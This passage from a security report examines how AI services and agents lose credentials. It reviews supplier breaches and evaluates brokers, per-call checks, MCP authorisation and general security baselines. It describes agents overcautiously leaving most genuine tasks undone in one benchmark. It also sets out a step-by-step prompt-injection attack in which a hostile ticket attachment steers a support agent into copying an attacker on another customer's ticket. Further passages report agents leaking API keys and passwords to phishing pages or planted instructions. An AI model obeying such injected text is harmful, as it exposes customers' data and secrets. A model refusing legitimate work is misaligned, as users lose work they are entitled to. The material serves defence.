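Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, used Fireworks to classify conversations with its AI assistant, a job much like the support assistant's sorting of questions. Notion (2026) gives this timeline:

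| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers reached a small set of data, which turns out to be artificial test data |
| 3 November | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 November | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks says the attackers may have reached customer data |
| 8 November | Fireworks confirms which data |
| 9 November | Notion contacts the affected customers |

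The data included transcripts of customers' chats with the assistant, from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Disconnecting within a day was sensible, but it couldn't recover what the attackers had already copied. The earlier decision about what to send was more useful, because for the vast majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where they came from, and they left out the results of the assistant's tool calls. Customers who had pasted passwords or API keys into a chat still had to replace them.

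Narrower permissions on a key would not have helped Notion much, because the supplier already held the transcripts. In that case, the useful limits are on how much data the customer sends and how long the supplier keeps it.

All three companies' incidents followed the first one at Fireworks, but David cautions that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind them.

The support assistant's company similarly gives its inference platform a key to the weights bucket and sends it customers' questions. The key should give access only to the weights file, and only from the platform's network. The application can remove names, account numbers and anything that looks like a password from each question before sending it, because the sorting model doesn't need them to recognise a billing complaint.

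### Qubole's access to its customers' accounts

Qubole processes data inside its customers' own AWS accounts, so it needs access to them. Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026) explain in *Trusted by Default* that platforms like this usually ask each customer to create a role, a set of permissions that another identity can take on temporarily. The role trusts the supplier's AWS account. To start work, the supplier names the role, gives an agreed value called an external ID and receives temporary credentials.

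Letting a supplier take on a role in a customer's account moves the secret to the supplier. The arrangement resembles the advice on workload identity in that neither side stores a long-term key for the customer's account. From 14 to 26 October 2026, someone used credentials from an AWS account associated with Qubole to take on roles in several customers' accounts. The intruder gave an external ID every time, and every request that the researchers attributed to the intruder succeeded. The intruder then collected secrets, tested other credentials found in the accounts and downloaded files, in some cases whole buckets.

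The customers' logs establish that Qubole's credentials were used, but they can't show how the intruder obtained them. The security company Sentra noticed the pattern across several of its customers and shared it with Wiz, where Morrow and colleagues work.

Most of the abused roles had no other use. In a majority of the affected accounts, the intruder's requests were the only ones from Qubole's account in October. Deleting an unused role would have closed this route without disrupting the customer's work.

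For customers who still used Qubole, a network rule looks like the best restriction. For part of the intrusion, the intruder used an identity that Qubole also used legitimately, but Qubole's requests came from Amazon's machines, while the intruder's came from a VPN and a server at another hosting company. Limiting each role to the buckets Qubole needed would also have helped, since the intruder read whatever each role could open.

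The customers' logs may not show which data was stolen. AWS's management log records when someone assumes a role or lists buckets, but not when they read individual files. A company has to switch on a separate log to record those reads, and Morrow and colleagues recommend doing so for any bucket with sensitive data.

### The cost of keeping permissions narrow

Engineers fairly complain that narrow permissions break things. If the assistant's developers add refunds and the application needs a new folder, its requests fail until someone changes the rules. If this happens late on a Friday, someone may well grant access to everything, intending to fix it on Monday. Permissions tend to grow because everyone notices the error when one is missing, but unneeded permissions cause no trouble until a thief finds them.

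The October cases fit this description. Fireworks had surplus permissions to remove after its breach, and most of the roles in the Qubole case were idle. Truffle Security's count of 768 leaked corporate AWS keys with full administrator rights suggests the same problem, because few programs need such rights. None of this measures how common the problem is. Morrow and colleagues, for example, saw only accounts that the intruder had entered, so their data omit former Qubole customers who had deleted the role.

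The complaint that narrow permissions break things is a good reason to apply them selectively, but not to give them up. Suppose they break the assistant six times a year, and each repair takes two hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. That costs $1,200 a year. Misuse of the assistant's cloud identity to run expensive models had an expected yearly loss of $30,000, so narrow permissions would pay for themselves if they prevented even a twentieth of that loss. The same effort would be wasted on a bucket of published help pages.

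Some restrictions also need much less upkeep than others. A list of permitted folders changes with every feature, but a network rule changes only when the company moves its servers, and a spending limit only when usage grows. Removing a supplier's unused role needs no upkeep. A company that can't maintain detailed permissions should start with these last three, and then use its logs to find permissions that no program has used for several months. As with old keys, it should disable those permissions before deleting them.

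## Credentials used by AI agents

So far the support assistant's model has only written drafts and ticket requests, and ordinary code has controlled what happens to them. An AI agent is a model that takes actions through tools, often over many steps. It reads the result of each step before choosing the next, so text in those results can affect how it uses the company's permissions.

Suppose the company turns the assistant into an agent that serves support staff as well as customers. The model can now search and change tickets, open attachments and send replies without anyone approving each step. The assistant's ticket token used to let it only create tickets. To make the new features work, the ticket team expands the token's permissions to include reading and changing any customer's ticket.

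### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate permissions on their behalf. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) credits the first description to Hardy. Server-side request forgery is similar, since the attacker uses the application's position on the network. An attacker can trick an agent through prompt injection.

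The widened ticket token makes this attack possible:

1. A hostile customer opens a ticket and attaches a document. One paragraph looks like a company procedure and calls for adding a certain email address to the copy list of another customer's ticket.
2. An employee asks the assistant to summarise the week's billing complaints.
3. The assistant opens the attachment. The model treats the paragraph as part of the job and requests the change.
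4. The application sends the request with the ticket token, and the ticket system accepts it because the token allows changes to any ticket.
5. The hostile customer receives a copy of every later message on the other customer's ticket.

Replacing the token would not help, because the attacker never had it and the new token would have the same permissions. The company's earlier safeguard, taking the customer's name from the session instead of the model's output, doesn't help here either, because the session belongs to an employee who is allowed to change any ticket.

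*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case involving two agents. A user asks one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the agent forwards to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and carries out the request. It can check who is calling, but it cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

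Models differ widely in how often they attempt a forbidden action when injected instructions present it as necessary for the task. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests of 27 models, in which the 15 flagship models attempted the action in an average of 19% of trials and the 12 cheaper models in 60%. The tests took place in a sandbox, and some of the cheaper models, such as GPT-4o mini, are now old. The difference still matters for customer support, where a company handling thousands of questions a day has a strong reason to choose a cheap model.

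### Three places for the key

In the simplest design, the key is in the model's context because a user pasted it into the chat or a developer wrote it into the system prompt. A prompt injection can then make the model repeat the key in a reply or a web request. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* points out that the conversation history, logs and the agent's long-term memory may hold further copies. Deleting the original message does not remove them.

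A common alternative is to keep the key in the agent's environment, meaning the settings and files of the machine it runs on. The key isn't normally in the model's input, but many agents can run commands that read it from the environment. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that environment variables put the secrets of several services in one place, and that reading them leaves no trace in the file system. In a test case from *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026), an ordinary-looking procedure document contains an instruction to put the project's API key and database password in a draft reply "for reconciliation", and the agent includes both in the message it sends.

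A safer version of this design fetches the key only when a tool needs it. Google Cloud's *Manage secrets for external services in Agent Development Kit* describes agent code that reads a secret from the secrets manager and uses it in a call without sending it to the model. This works well if the model can only choose among fixed tools, but if the model can also write and run code under the same identity, that code could fetch the secret too.

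The third design uses a broker, a separate program that holds the key, receives the agent's request and makes the call itself. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a system for healthcare in which the broker runs in its own container beside each agent, adds the key to outgoing requests and limits their rate, size and destination. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype in which the broker gives the agent permission for a narrow action, such as one kind of web request, instead of a key that the agent could both use and reveal.

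| Where the key is | What a successful injection could obtain |
|---|---|
| The model's context | The key itself, and any action the agent can take |
| The environment of an agent that can run code | The key, any other secrets stored there, and any action the agent can take |
| The environment of an agent with only fixed tools | Any action the tools allow, and the key if a tool prints it |
| A broker | Any call the broker accepts, and the data it returns |

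Like an AI gateway, a broker gathers many keys in one place, so the company has to protect it accordingly. The broker should also run where the agent cannot read its memory or change its settings.

### Keys that reach the model by accident

Credentials in an agent's environment can easily end up in its context. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills from a public marketplace. A skill is a package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. The researchers searched the skills for credentials, ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake keys, and reviewed the results by hand. They found that 520 skills (3.1%) leaked credentials, 83 of them deliberately.

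Of the 1,371 accidental problems, 1,007 (73.5%) arose because a developer printed a program's settings while debugging and left the line in. In ordinary software the output usually goes to a screen or a log, but agent software captures it and adds it to the model's context. A company that keeps its keys out of the prompts it writes can therefore still expose them to the model by installing a skill with this flaw.

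Configuration files are another source of leaks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools, and users often list their tools and the keys for them in a configuration file. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 different secrets in such files. Google API keys made up 19.2% of the valid ones, and PostgreSQL database logins made up 14%. GitGuardian partly blames the instructions for MCP tools, which often recommend putting credentials directly in the file.

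The 24,008 secrets in these files were less than 0.1% of the 28.65 million that GitGuardian found on GitHub in 2025. GitGuardian does not say how many files it studied, so the share that contain secrets cannot be calculated. An exposed database login may also do far more harm than an exposed web search key.

Agents that write code can also leak keys. Commits made with Claude Code have a leak rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. Users may partly explain the difference, as GitGuardian notes that some ignore warnings or explicitly ask the tool to include sensitive information. Commits made with an agent may also be larger, and so have more chances to contain a key.

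Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in 72% of the cases where a developer had written a credential into a skill's code. But AI may have helped write most of the other skills too, so this figure doesn't show that AI assistance makes the mistake more likely. A fair test would compare the same developers doing similar work with and without an AI tool. Companies can already scan every commit for secrets before publication, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

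### Agents that log in for their users

Some agents need passwords because they log in to websites for people. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on fictional websites with made-up account details. In one part of the test, the user supplied an address and asked the agent to log in. Half of the 512 cases were genuine, and the other half used a deceptive address or an insecure connection.

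All seven models gave away credentials. In the unsafe cases, the leak rate ranged from 19.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 76.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The models rarely refused genuine logins, so the main problem was that they did not check the address. When the researchers supplied the official address and told GPT-5 mini to compare the addresses, its leak rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%.

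The headline rates include cases where the agent sends the password to the right website over an unencrypted connection, which many people would not call phishing. Claude Opus 4.8 did this 90.6% of the time, but gave its password to a misspelled address only 9.4% of the time. Without the unencrypted cases, its overall leak rate would fall from 31.2% to about 23%. Sending a password unencrypted is still a failure because an eavesdropper can read it, but the attacker needs access to the network.

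In another part of the test, the agents sorted an inbox without being asked to log in anywhere. Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in only 1.8% of the phishing cases but left 88.3% of the genuine requests undone. Ahmed and colleagues treat the undone requests as a loss of usefulness. They might also reflect sensible caution, since many people would prefer an agent to ask before entering their password in response to an email.

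The researchers did not test a broker, but they count a destination as safe only if it is the official address with a valid encrypted connection. By that definition, a broker that released passwords only to safe destinations would have leaked none, however persuasive the phishing page. But preventing leaks would not have ensured that the agent completed its task. When a phishing message concerned a genuine task, the best model reached the real site on its own without leaking anything in only 27.7% of cases. Opus 4.8 leaked nothing in that part of the test but also never completed the task.

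### Hiding the key and limiting the authority

Hiding the key from the agent is arguably enough, because most of the losses from stolen model access come from copied keys, like the one in Wiz's Case A. If the agent never has the key, nobody can copy it from the agent. An attacker who takes over the agent has access only while controlling it, and gets no key to resell.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* supports the claim about copying with 16 checks of a commercial broker, run by Corvic AI, the company that sells it. Code in the agent's sandbox called GitHub successfully, although the researchers found no key in its environment variables, its outgoing request or the files most likely to contain one. They also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, and none had received the key. The checks did not include redirects or a hostile destination,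 so they cover only the simpler ways of extracting a key.

The argument fails when the attacker wants the agent to act and doesn't need its key. Suppose a broker holds the ticket token in the earlier attack. The model requests the same change to the copy list, the broker recognises the assistant and adds the token, and the ticket system accepts the call. The hostile customer still receives the other customer's messages. Even five minutes of control can have lasting effects, because the address stays on the copy list until someone notices it.

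Corvic AI's researchers reach much the same conclusion. They scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, with a maximum of 25. Using the broker lowers the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but lowers the score for a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, and they did not run a prompt injection test, but their assessment is more credible because a vendor is calling its own product "necessary rather than sufficient".

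Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, compared agents with and without a stricter kind of broker, which checks permissions as well as credentials. Without it, a main agent passed one broad credential to its helpers, and the software left the model to decide what to allow. They tested four attacks by someone who controlled the model: misusing the agent's authority, replaying a stolen token, gaining extra permissions and exploiting a compromised helper. All four succeeded without the broker, but it blocked them all when it was used.

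The researchers also simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker took over a helper agent. The helper could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated system with the broad credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The size of this difference follows almost directly from the set-up, because each helper's token covered only its own small task. The experiment therefore demonstrates the effect of narrow permissions better than the effect of hidden keys. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

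#### Checking each call

A broker therefore has to check what the agent is trying to do. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes between choosing which tools an agent has and authorising each call with its actual values. An agent may be allowed to use a tool that changes a merchant's bank account, but that does not make every account number acceptable. Mellafe Zuvic examined three popular agent toolkits, LangChain (with LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that all three limit the available tools but none checks the values against a policy by default.

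In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed request to send a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain made the change in a mock payment system. A checking program called ScopeGate refused the same request because the account was not on the merchant's approved list. ScopeGate also checks that the agent is allowed to use the tool and that any amount is within a limit, and it refuses anything its rules do not cover.

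In further tests, ScopeGate blocked 48 prepared attempts to get round it and 29 by a model that could see why earlier ones had failed. An earlier version of ScopeGate accepted the special value "not a number" as a payment amount, because that value never counts as greater than the limit. The tests are small, and Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the program and the tests, but the principle is sound. The approved list has to come from somewhere the model cannot change, or an injection could add the attacker's account to it.

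For the support assistant, the broker could restrict a ticket's copy list to addresses registered to that ticket's customer. This would have stopped the attack, whatever the model requested. If the company later adds refunds, limiting them to $50 each and 20 a day would cap losses from unauthorised refunds at $1,000 a day.

Such rules do not prevent the misuse of permitted actions. For example, a hostile document might lead the assistant to send the wrong bank details to the correct customer on the correct ticket. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes tracking where data came from and which agent holds it, and checking every email, upload or note to memory outside the model. A simpler precaution is to have an employee approve any reply that contains payment details. Approval works best when limited to a few serious actions, because people who see a hundred requests a day will probably stop reading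 them.

### Acting with the user's rights

The assistant's ticket token covers every customer because it belongs to the assistant rather than to an individual user. With delegated access, the assistant acts with the rights of the user it serves. The ticket system receives a token issued for that user and rejects any request the user could not make directly.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to list everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does. If the agent uses its own rights to answer, it becomes a confused deputy for its own user. If it used a token delegated by the employee, the database would reject the query. Likewise, if the support assistant used a token delegated by the customer, an injected instruction could reach only that customer's tickets.

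Delegated access helps less when the user has broad rights. The employee in the ticket attack is allowed to change any ticket, so a token with all the employee's rights would also have allowed the change. *Silent Egress* (2026) explains how this differs from the traditional problem, in which a program is unsure whom it is serving. The assistant serves the right person, but the model cannot reliably distinguish that person's request from instructions in a document. The delegated token should therefore carry only the rights the task needs. Summarising complaints only requires permission to read tickets, so a read-only token would have stopped the attack.

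#### The rules of the Model Context Protocol

MCP supports delegated access for tools reached over the web. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of an AI application that calls them. The current version dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, but describes how it should work for web-based servers that use it:

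1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses and indicates where to get one.
2. The user logs in there and approves specific permissions, called scopes, such as reading files.
3. The client receives a token that works only for that server.
4. If a later action needs another scope, the server refuses it and names the missing scope, and the client can ask for a new token.

The server must reject tokens issued for any other service. To call another service, such as the ticket system, it must obtain a separate token and must not forward the client's. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding could bypass usage limits and make the logs misleading. The guide uses "confused deputy" in a narrower sense, for an attack in which a shared MCP server and a remembered approval let a stranger's client gain access without the user's consent.

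These rules do not cover programs that run on the user's own computer and communicate directly with the AI application. Those programs take their credentials from the environment, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

Companies can also let their login system decide which MCP servers employees may use. Carleton's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) announced in June that the MCP extension for this was stable. An employee signs in once, and the client exchanges a signed statement from the login system for a token at each approved server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, the company can withdraw an employee's access centrally. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) notes that the extension controls connections and scopes but does not inspect individual actions. It would allow the change to the copy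 list if the employee's token allowed changes to tickets.

Delegation from one agent to another is less developed. Dantuluri and Sundi found that the July rules do not require permissions to narrow at each step, nor do they require a record of the chain of agents behind a request. In the invoice example, MCP would not by itself carry the read-only limit from the first agent to the finance agent.

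Many MCP servers lack basic protections. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 working servers on the public internet. About 41% required no credential, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30% used OAuth, the standard on which MCP's rules are based. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 servers tested lacked OAuth, a higher share than in the first study but from a smaller and different sample.

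Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records. All 119 OAuth servers they tested had at least one flaw, though the result may not hold for OAuth servers that don't allow automatic registration or that outsiders can't test. The most common flaws were in how servers registered new clients. In one of them, an attacker registers a client with a return address the attacker controls. When a user approves the login, the attacker receives a code that can be exchanged for a token.

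## What general cyber hygiene baselines cover

The countermeasures so far came from studying one system, the support assistant. Many companies start instead from a cyber hygiene baseline, a short list of security measures that every organisation should have, whatever threats it faces. Typical measures include installing updates quickly and removing the accounts of people who have left.

A baseline sets the same security measures for everyone in advance, rather than deriving them from a threat model of each system. A company can therefore follow it without drawing a diagram or estimating probabilities, and an outsider can check the result item by item. The drawback is that the measures aren't tailored to the company's own system, so a company with a fine-tuned model gets the same list as a bakery.

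The Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2025) based its list of measures on the threats to a typical organisation. It used breach data to pick the five most important types of attack, broke each into steps and examined which measures counter them. This is a sensible way to serve thousands of organisations at once, but the analysis can leave out an attack that was rare when the data was collected, even if it is the main danger to a particular company.

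### Four baselines in current use

#### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations. The National Cyber Security Centre's current requirements for it, *Cyber Essentials* (2026), cover five areas: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control and malware protection.

An organisation must include its cloud services in the assessment. A cloud service here is any shared online service that the organisation accesses through an account and that stores or processes its data, so the support assistant's managed model and inference platform both count. The provider can carry out some of the measures if it has committed to them in its contract or security documents, but the customer is always responsible for user access control.

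Logging in to a cloud service must always involve multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. *Upcoming Changes to the Cyber Essentials scheme*, from IASME, the company that runs the scheme, states this a little more loosely, requiring MFA wherever it is available. Updates that fix serious flaws must be installed within 14 days. According to IASME's *Important Update*, the marking of answers about MFA and updates became stricter in April 2026.

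The account rules cover people's accounts, including those a supplier uses if the organisation owns them, but include nothing on API keys or other credentials that programs use. Custom-built parts of web applications are out of scope, and NCSC refers developers to a separate code of practice. The assistant's own code, which handles its keys and builds its prompts, is therefore not assessed.

NCSC tells organisations not to make passwords expire regularly. That is good advice for passwords people have to remember, since they tend to respond to forced changes with a weaker password or a predictable variation on the old one. But it could mislead a company that applied it to keys, because replacing a key used by a program doesn't carry that risk.

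#### The first group of the CIS Controls

The CIS Controls are a much longer list, which CIS divides into three implementation groups for organisations with different risks and resources. It calls the first group "essential cyber hygiene". *CIS Controls v8.1* from myctrl.tools counts 56 measures in this group. CIS used to call part of its first six controls "hygiene", but small companies got stuck on the early items and never reached later ones such as backups. The groups now include measures from across the whole list.

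The first CIS group includes MFA for administrators and for internet-facing applications that support it. It also includes monthly updates, unique passwords, disabling dormant accounts and collecting logs. Several measures that matter for stolen model access come later. CIS's handout on its groups places the service account inventory in the second group. Weekly log reviews also start in the second, and collecting logs from service providers starts in the third. A company in the first group might therefore record a thief's requests without anyone being required to review them.

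CIS designed the first group for small and medium-sized organisations with little security expertise, whose data is mostly about their own staff and finances. The support assistant's company stores its customers' complaints and billing questions, so it belongs in the second group. Some gaps between baselines and AI services arise because companies choose too low a level.

#### The US Cybersecurity Performance Goals

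CISA, the US cyber security agency, publishes voluntary goals aimed mainly at critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies. It announced the current version in *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (December 2025). ExecutiveGov, a news site, reports that this version added goals for third-party risk, communication during incidents and "zero trust", which means checking every request, even those from inside the network.

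Yubico's *Raising the security bar for critical infrastructure* emphasises phishing-resistant MFA, separate credentials for all accounts and contexts, and the risk from outside firms that manage a company's systems. Yubico sells security keys, so its focus on MFA is unsurprising. The rule on separate credentials is also useful for programs, because it would stop a company from giving several of them the same key. An earlier edition, from 2023, also told organisations not to store credentials in plain text, which would rule out putting an API key in an application's code. This is the clearest statement on stored keys in any of the four baselines.

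Each goal can also list the attack techniques it addresses. The earlier version of CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)*, for example, lists them under the goal for keeping an inventory of equipment. A team can compare these techniques directly with those in its threat model.

#### The Essential Eight and its successor

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence and cyber security agency, first published the maturity model for its Essential Eight in 2017. The eight strategies are to update applications, update operating systems, use MFA, restrict administrators' privileges, control which programs can run, restrict Microsoft Office macros (small programs inside documents), tighten the settings of common applications, and make backups. An organisation carries them out at one of three maturity levels.

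ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* sets the fastest update schedule of the four. Even at Level One, an organisation has 48 hours to fix a flaw in an online service if the vendor rates it as critical or a working attack exists. Level One also requires MFA for staff and for customers of services that hold sensitive customer data. Those customers may include users of the support assistant.

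Credentials for service accounts first appear at Level Two, where they must be "long, unique, unpredictable and managed". This requirement strengthens passwords that administrators make up. An API key is already long, unique and unpredictable when the provider issues it, so only "managed" adds a requirement, and it does not specify when the key should expire or where to store it.

The Essential Eight is also a poor fit for cloud services. In iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*, Chris Horlyck, who leads ASD's work on resilience, explains that ASD designed it for computers on an organisation's own premises, before most organisations used the cloud. On 15 October 2026, ASD launched a successor, the ASD Essentials, with separate chapters for office IT, industrial equipment and cloud. The cloud chapter is for organisations that get all their technology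 as finished software or managed platforms, which doesn't describe a company that rents GPU machines and runs its own model server.

The Essential Eight is still available, but Horlyck expected ASD to begin phasing it out after about a year and retire it after two.

### The evidence that baselines work

There is little serious dispute about how updates and MFA stop attacks. It is harder to measure how much harm a baseline prevents in practice, because organisations choose whether to adopt one.

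The UK government has often said that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. A comparison like this can be badly misleading if careful organisations are more likely to adopt the controls. Suppose certification has no effect on claims, and half of all firms are careful and make a claim in 2% of years, while the other half are careless and make one in 8%. If 80% of the careful firms and 20% of the careless ones get certified, the claim rate is 3.2% among certified firms and 6.8% among the rest. Certified firms would still make 53% fewer claims.

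Selection would have to be far stronger than in this example to produce a difference of 92% by itself. The controls therefore probably do some good, but the figure is likely to overstate their effect. Firms may also differ in size, industry and insurance terms. A fairer test would offer free help with certification to a random half of an insurer's client firms, then compare claims between the two halves.

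The American evidence doesn't establish that the goals themselves improved security. According to ExecutiveGov, a CISA report found that security had improved since the goals were introduced across 7,791 critical infrastructure organisations enrolled in the agency's vulnerability scanning service. But these organisations had volunteered for scanning, and the results may have prompted them to make repairs even without the goals. An outside scan also looks for visible flaws, such as out-of-date software, and would not normally detect an API key in a private message or a thief using one.

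In Australia, the published figures mostly measure compliance. IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* reports that 22% of federal government bodies reached Level Two overall in 2025, up from 15% a year earlier but below the 25% of 2023. ASD attributes the drop from 2023 to its decision to tighten Level Two in November 2023. Horlyck told iTnews that such changes had made agencies appear to be getting worse when their security had not changed. If the standard changes between measurements, even the trend in compliance is hard to interpret, and these percentages do not measure incidents.

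The new Australian framework may be harder still to measure. According to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026), it gives organisations more freedom in how they achieve each outcome. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, the magazine's publisher, welcomed the change but warned that its success would depend on the people carrying it out. The society also certifies IT professionals, so it benefits if organisations worry about assessors' qualifications. He is still right that assessors can disagree more easily about whether security works than about whether an update is installed. One of the main advantages of a baseline over a threat model is that outsiders can easily check it, and ASD has given up some of that ease to let the framework better fit each organisation.

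All this evidence concerns organisations in general, so a company can't use it to estimate how much a baseline would reduce losses from an AI service.

### The support assistant's threats

The table below rates how well the four baselines cover some of the threats to the assistant. "Covered" means the baseline requires a measure that would usually stop the threat, and "partly" means a required measure would help in some cases. The Essential Eight column refers to Level One. The ratings are judgements, and an assessor could reasonably dispute several of the "partly" entries.

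| Threat | Cyber Essentials | CIS, first group | US goals | Essential Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone logs in with an administrator's stolen password | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A fake login page captures an administrator's password and one-time code | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| An attacker uses a known flaw in the web server | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
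| A stranger finds the inference platform's key in published code | Not covered | Not covered | Partly | Not covered |
| A thief runs expensive models because no spending cap exists | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A customer uses prompt injection to open a ticket in another's name | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The assistant reveals another customer's notes | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
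| A model file runs hidden code on a server | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not covered |
| A thief takes the supplier's key to the weights bucket | Partly | Partly | Partly | Not covered |

#### Logins and updates

MFA makes a stolen password much less useful, but a fake login page can capture both the password and the one-time code and pass them to the real site within seconds. Physical security keys prevent this. Cyber Essentials accepts them but also accepts codes sent by text message, and the Essential Eight does not require phishing-resistant MFA for staff until Level Two. The assistant's company should require security keys for its administrators now, even if its baseline does not.

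All four baselines address known flaws, but their deadlines range from 48 hours to a month. A month is a long time to leave a model server on the public internet unpatched. Cyber Essentials counts libraries as software, so a company that loads models with Keras would have to install fixes for serious flaws like those Digregorio and colleagues found, although no baseline mentions model files.

#### Keys and spending

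MFA does not protect a fixed API key, because a program cannot answer a phone prompt and the endpoint accepts the key without one. A company could therefore truthfully report that all its staff use MFA while its platform key sits in a public code repository.

None of the four lists includes spending caps, probably because most of these measures were developed when an intruder in an office network could steal data or stop work, but could not run up a bill of $100,000 a day. A baseline based on past breaches would leave out a control that most victims did not need.

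#### Prompts, model files and suppliers

None of these baselines covers prompt injection or an application that retrieves the wrong customer's notes. Both depend on how the developers built the application, and Cyber Essentials leaves custom code out of scope. Its user access rules don't help either, because the application's identity is working as the company configured it.

Malware rules give some protection against a malicious model file. Under Cyber Essentials, an organisation can use anti-malware software on Windows and Mac computers or allow only approved, signed applications to run on any device. Many cloud servers run Linux, so they need the second method. But this method may not stop code hidden in a model file, because the code runs inside the program that opens the file, such as Python, which is usually approved. The Essential Eight requires application control only on workstations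 at Level One and extends it to internet-facing servers at Level Two.

The company owns the account that the supplier's key to the weights bucket belongs to, so Cyber Essentials brings that account into scope and requires the company to remove it once the supplier no longer needs it. CIS also includes disabling dormant accounts in its first group. These rules would shorten how long a forgotten key works, but while a key is still in use, they don't restrict it to one file or one network.

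#### How much of the risk remains

Before any countermeasures, the threats to the assistant, including misuse of its cloud identity, had a total expected loss of about $258,000 a year. The threat to the administrators' logins accounted for $80,000 of this, or 31%, so more than two thirds of the expected loss would remain even if MFA removed that threat completely. Installing software updates promptly would reduce the loss further by closing one way for an intruder to reach the session-signing key or the cloud identity, but the invented figures are too rough to show by how much.

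The baseline is still worth adopting because it deals with the largest single threat on the list with a measure that is easy to set up.

### Whether hygiene is enough for an AI service

The case for doing more than a baseline has three premises:

1. A baseline protects a company only against the kinds of attack that its measures address.
2. The four baselines mostly address staff logins, devices and software updates.
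3. AI services suffer large losses through other routes.

If all three hold, a company that runs an AI service and stops at the baseline is still exposed to large losses.

The first premise needs a qualification, because a measure that blocks an attacker's way in can prevent a crime that its writers had never heard of. For example, a prompt update to the web server would probably have prevented the LLMjacking that Brucato reported in 2024, if a fix was available at the time.

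The second premise is accurate for Cyber Essentials and for Level One of the Essential Eight. It is less accurate for the US goals, which include rules on separate credentials and suppliers, and for the later groups of the CIS Controls, which include an inventory of service accounts. A company that chose the right CIS group would have a list of the accounts its programs use, but it would still have to decide how long each key should last and how much spending each key should allow.

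The third premise can be checked against the incidents already described.

| Incident | Way in | Would a baseline have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Brucato's 2024 case | Known flaw in a web server | Probably, through prompt updates |
| Open model servers | No login required | Yes, through firewall rules |
| METR | Stolen API key | Little, once the thief had the key |
| Fireworks AI, first incident | Stolen internal credentials | Only if they belonged to a staff account without MFA |
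| Uber | Stolen credentials for a storage environment that a supplier used | Only if they belonged to a person's account without MFA |
| Cursor | Access key that a supplier exposed | Little |
| Qubole's customers | Supplier's credentials, often with unused roles | Partly, by removing unused access |
| Google map keys | Published keys that later worked for Gemini | No |

Baseline hygiene would most clearly have helped with the open servers. Cyber Essentials requires organisations to block unauthenticated incoming connections by default, which would have prevented anyone who found a server's address from using its model. In most of the other cases, a baseline would have helped little, or only under conditions that outsiders cannot confirm. These incidents are not a random sample, since they became public partly because they were large or unusual. Large losses do happen by these routes, but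 the share of all losses that they make up cannot be estimated from these incidents.

#### The objection from ordinary failures

Defenders of baselines can point out that almost everything in this table is ordinary. Thieves stole a key, a supplier left one exposed, or a company forgot to remove old access. Three of the nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026 gave stolen credentials as the cause. Prompt injection has produced many striking experiments but little incident data, as OWASP acknowledges in its own ranking. On this view, a company should fix its ordinary credential problems before buying special AI defences.

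The objection is right about the facts and the priorities, but it treats two kinds of credential, staff passwords and programs' API keys, as one problem. The baselines contain detailed rules for staff passwords (MFA, separate administrator accounts, limits on guessing, and removal when someone leaves) but at most a line or two on API keys. GitGuardian found that most old leaked secrets still work, which is what one would expect if hardly anyone had a rule requiring them to act. A company could meet Cyber Essentials in full and still have an API key that has no expiry date and whose use nobody monitors.

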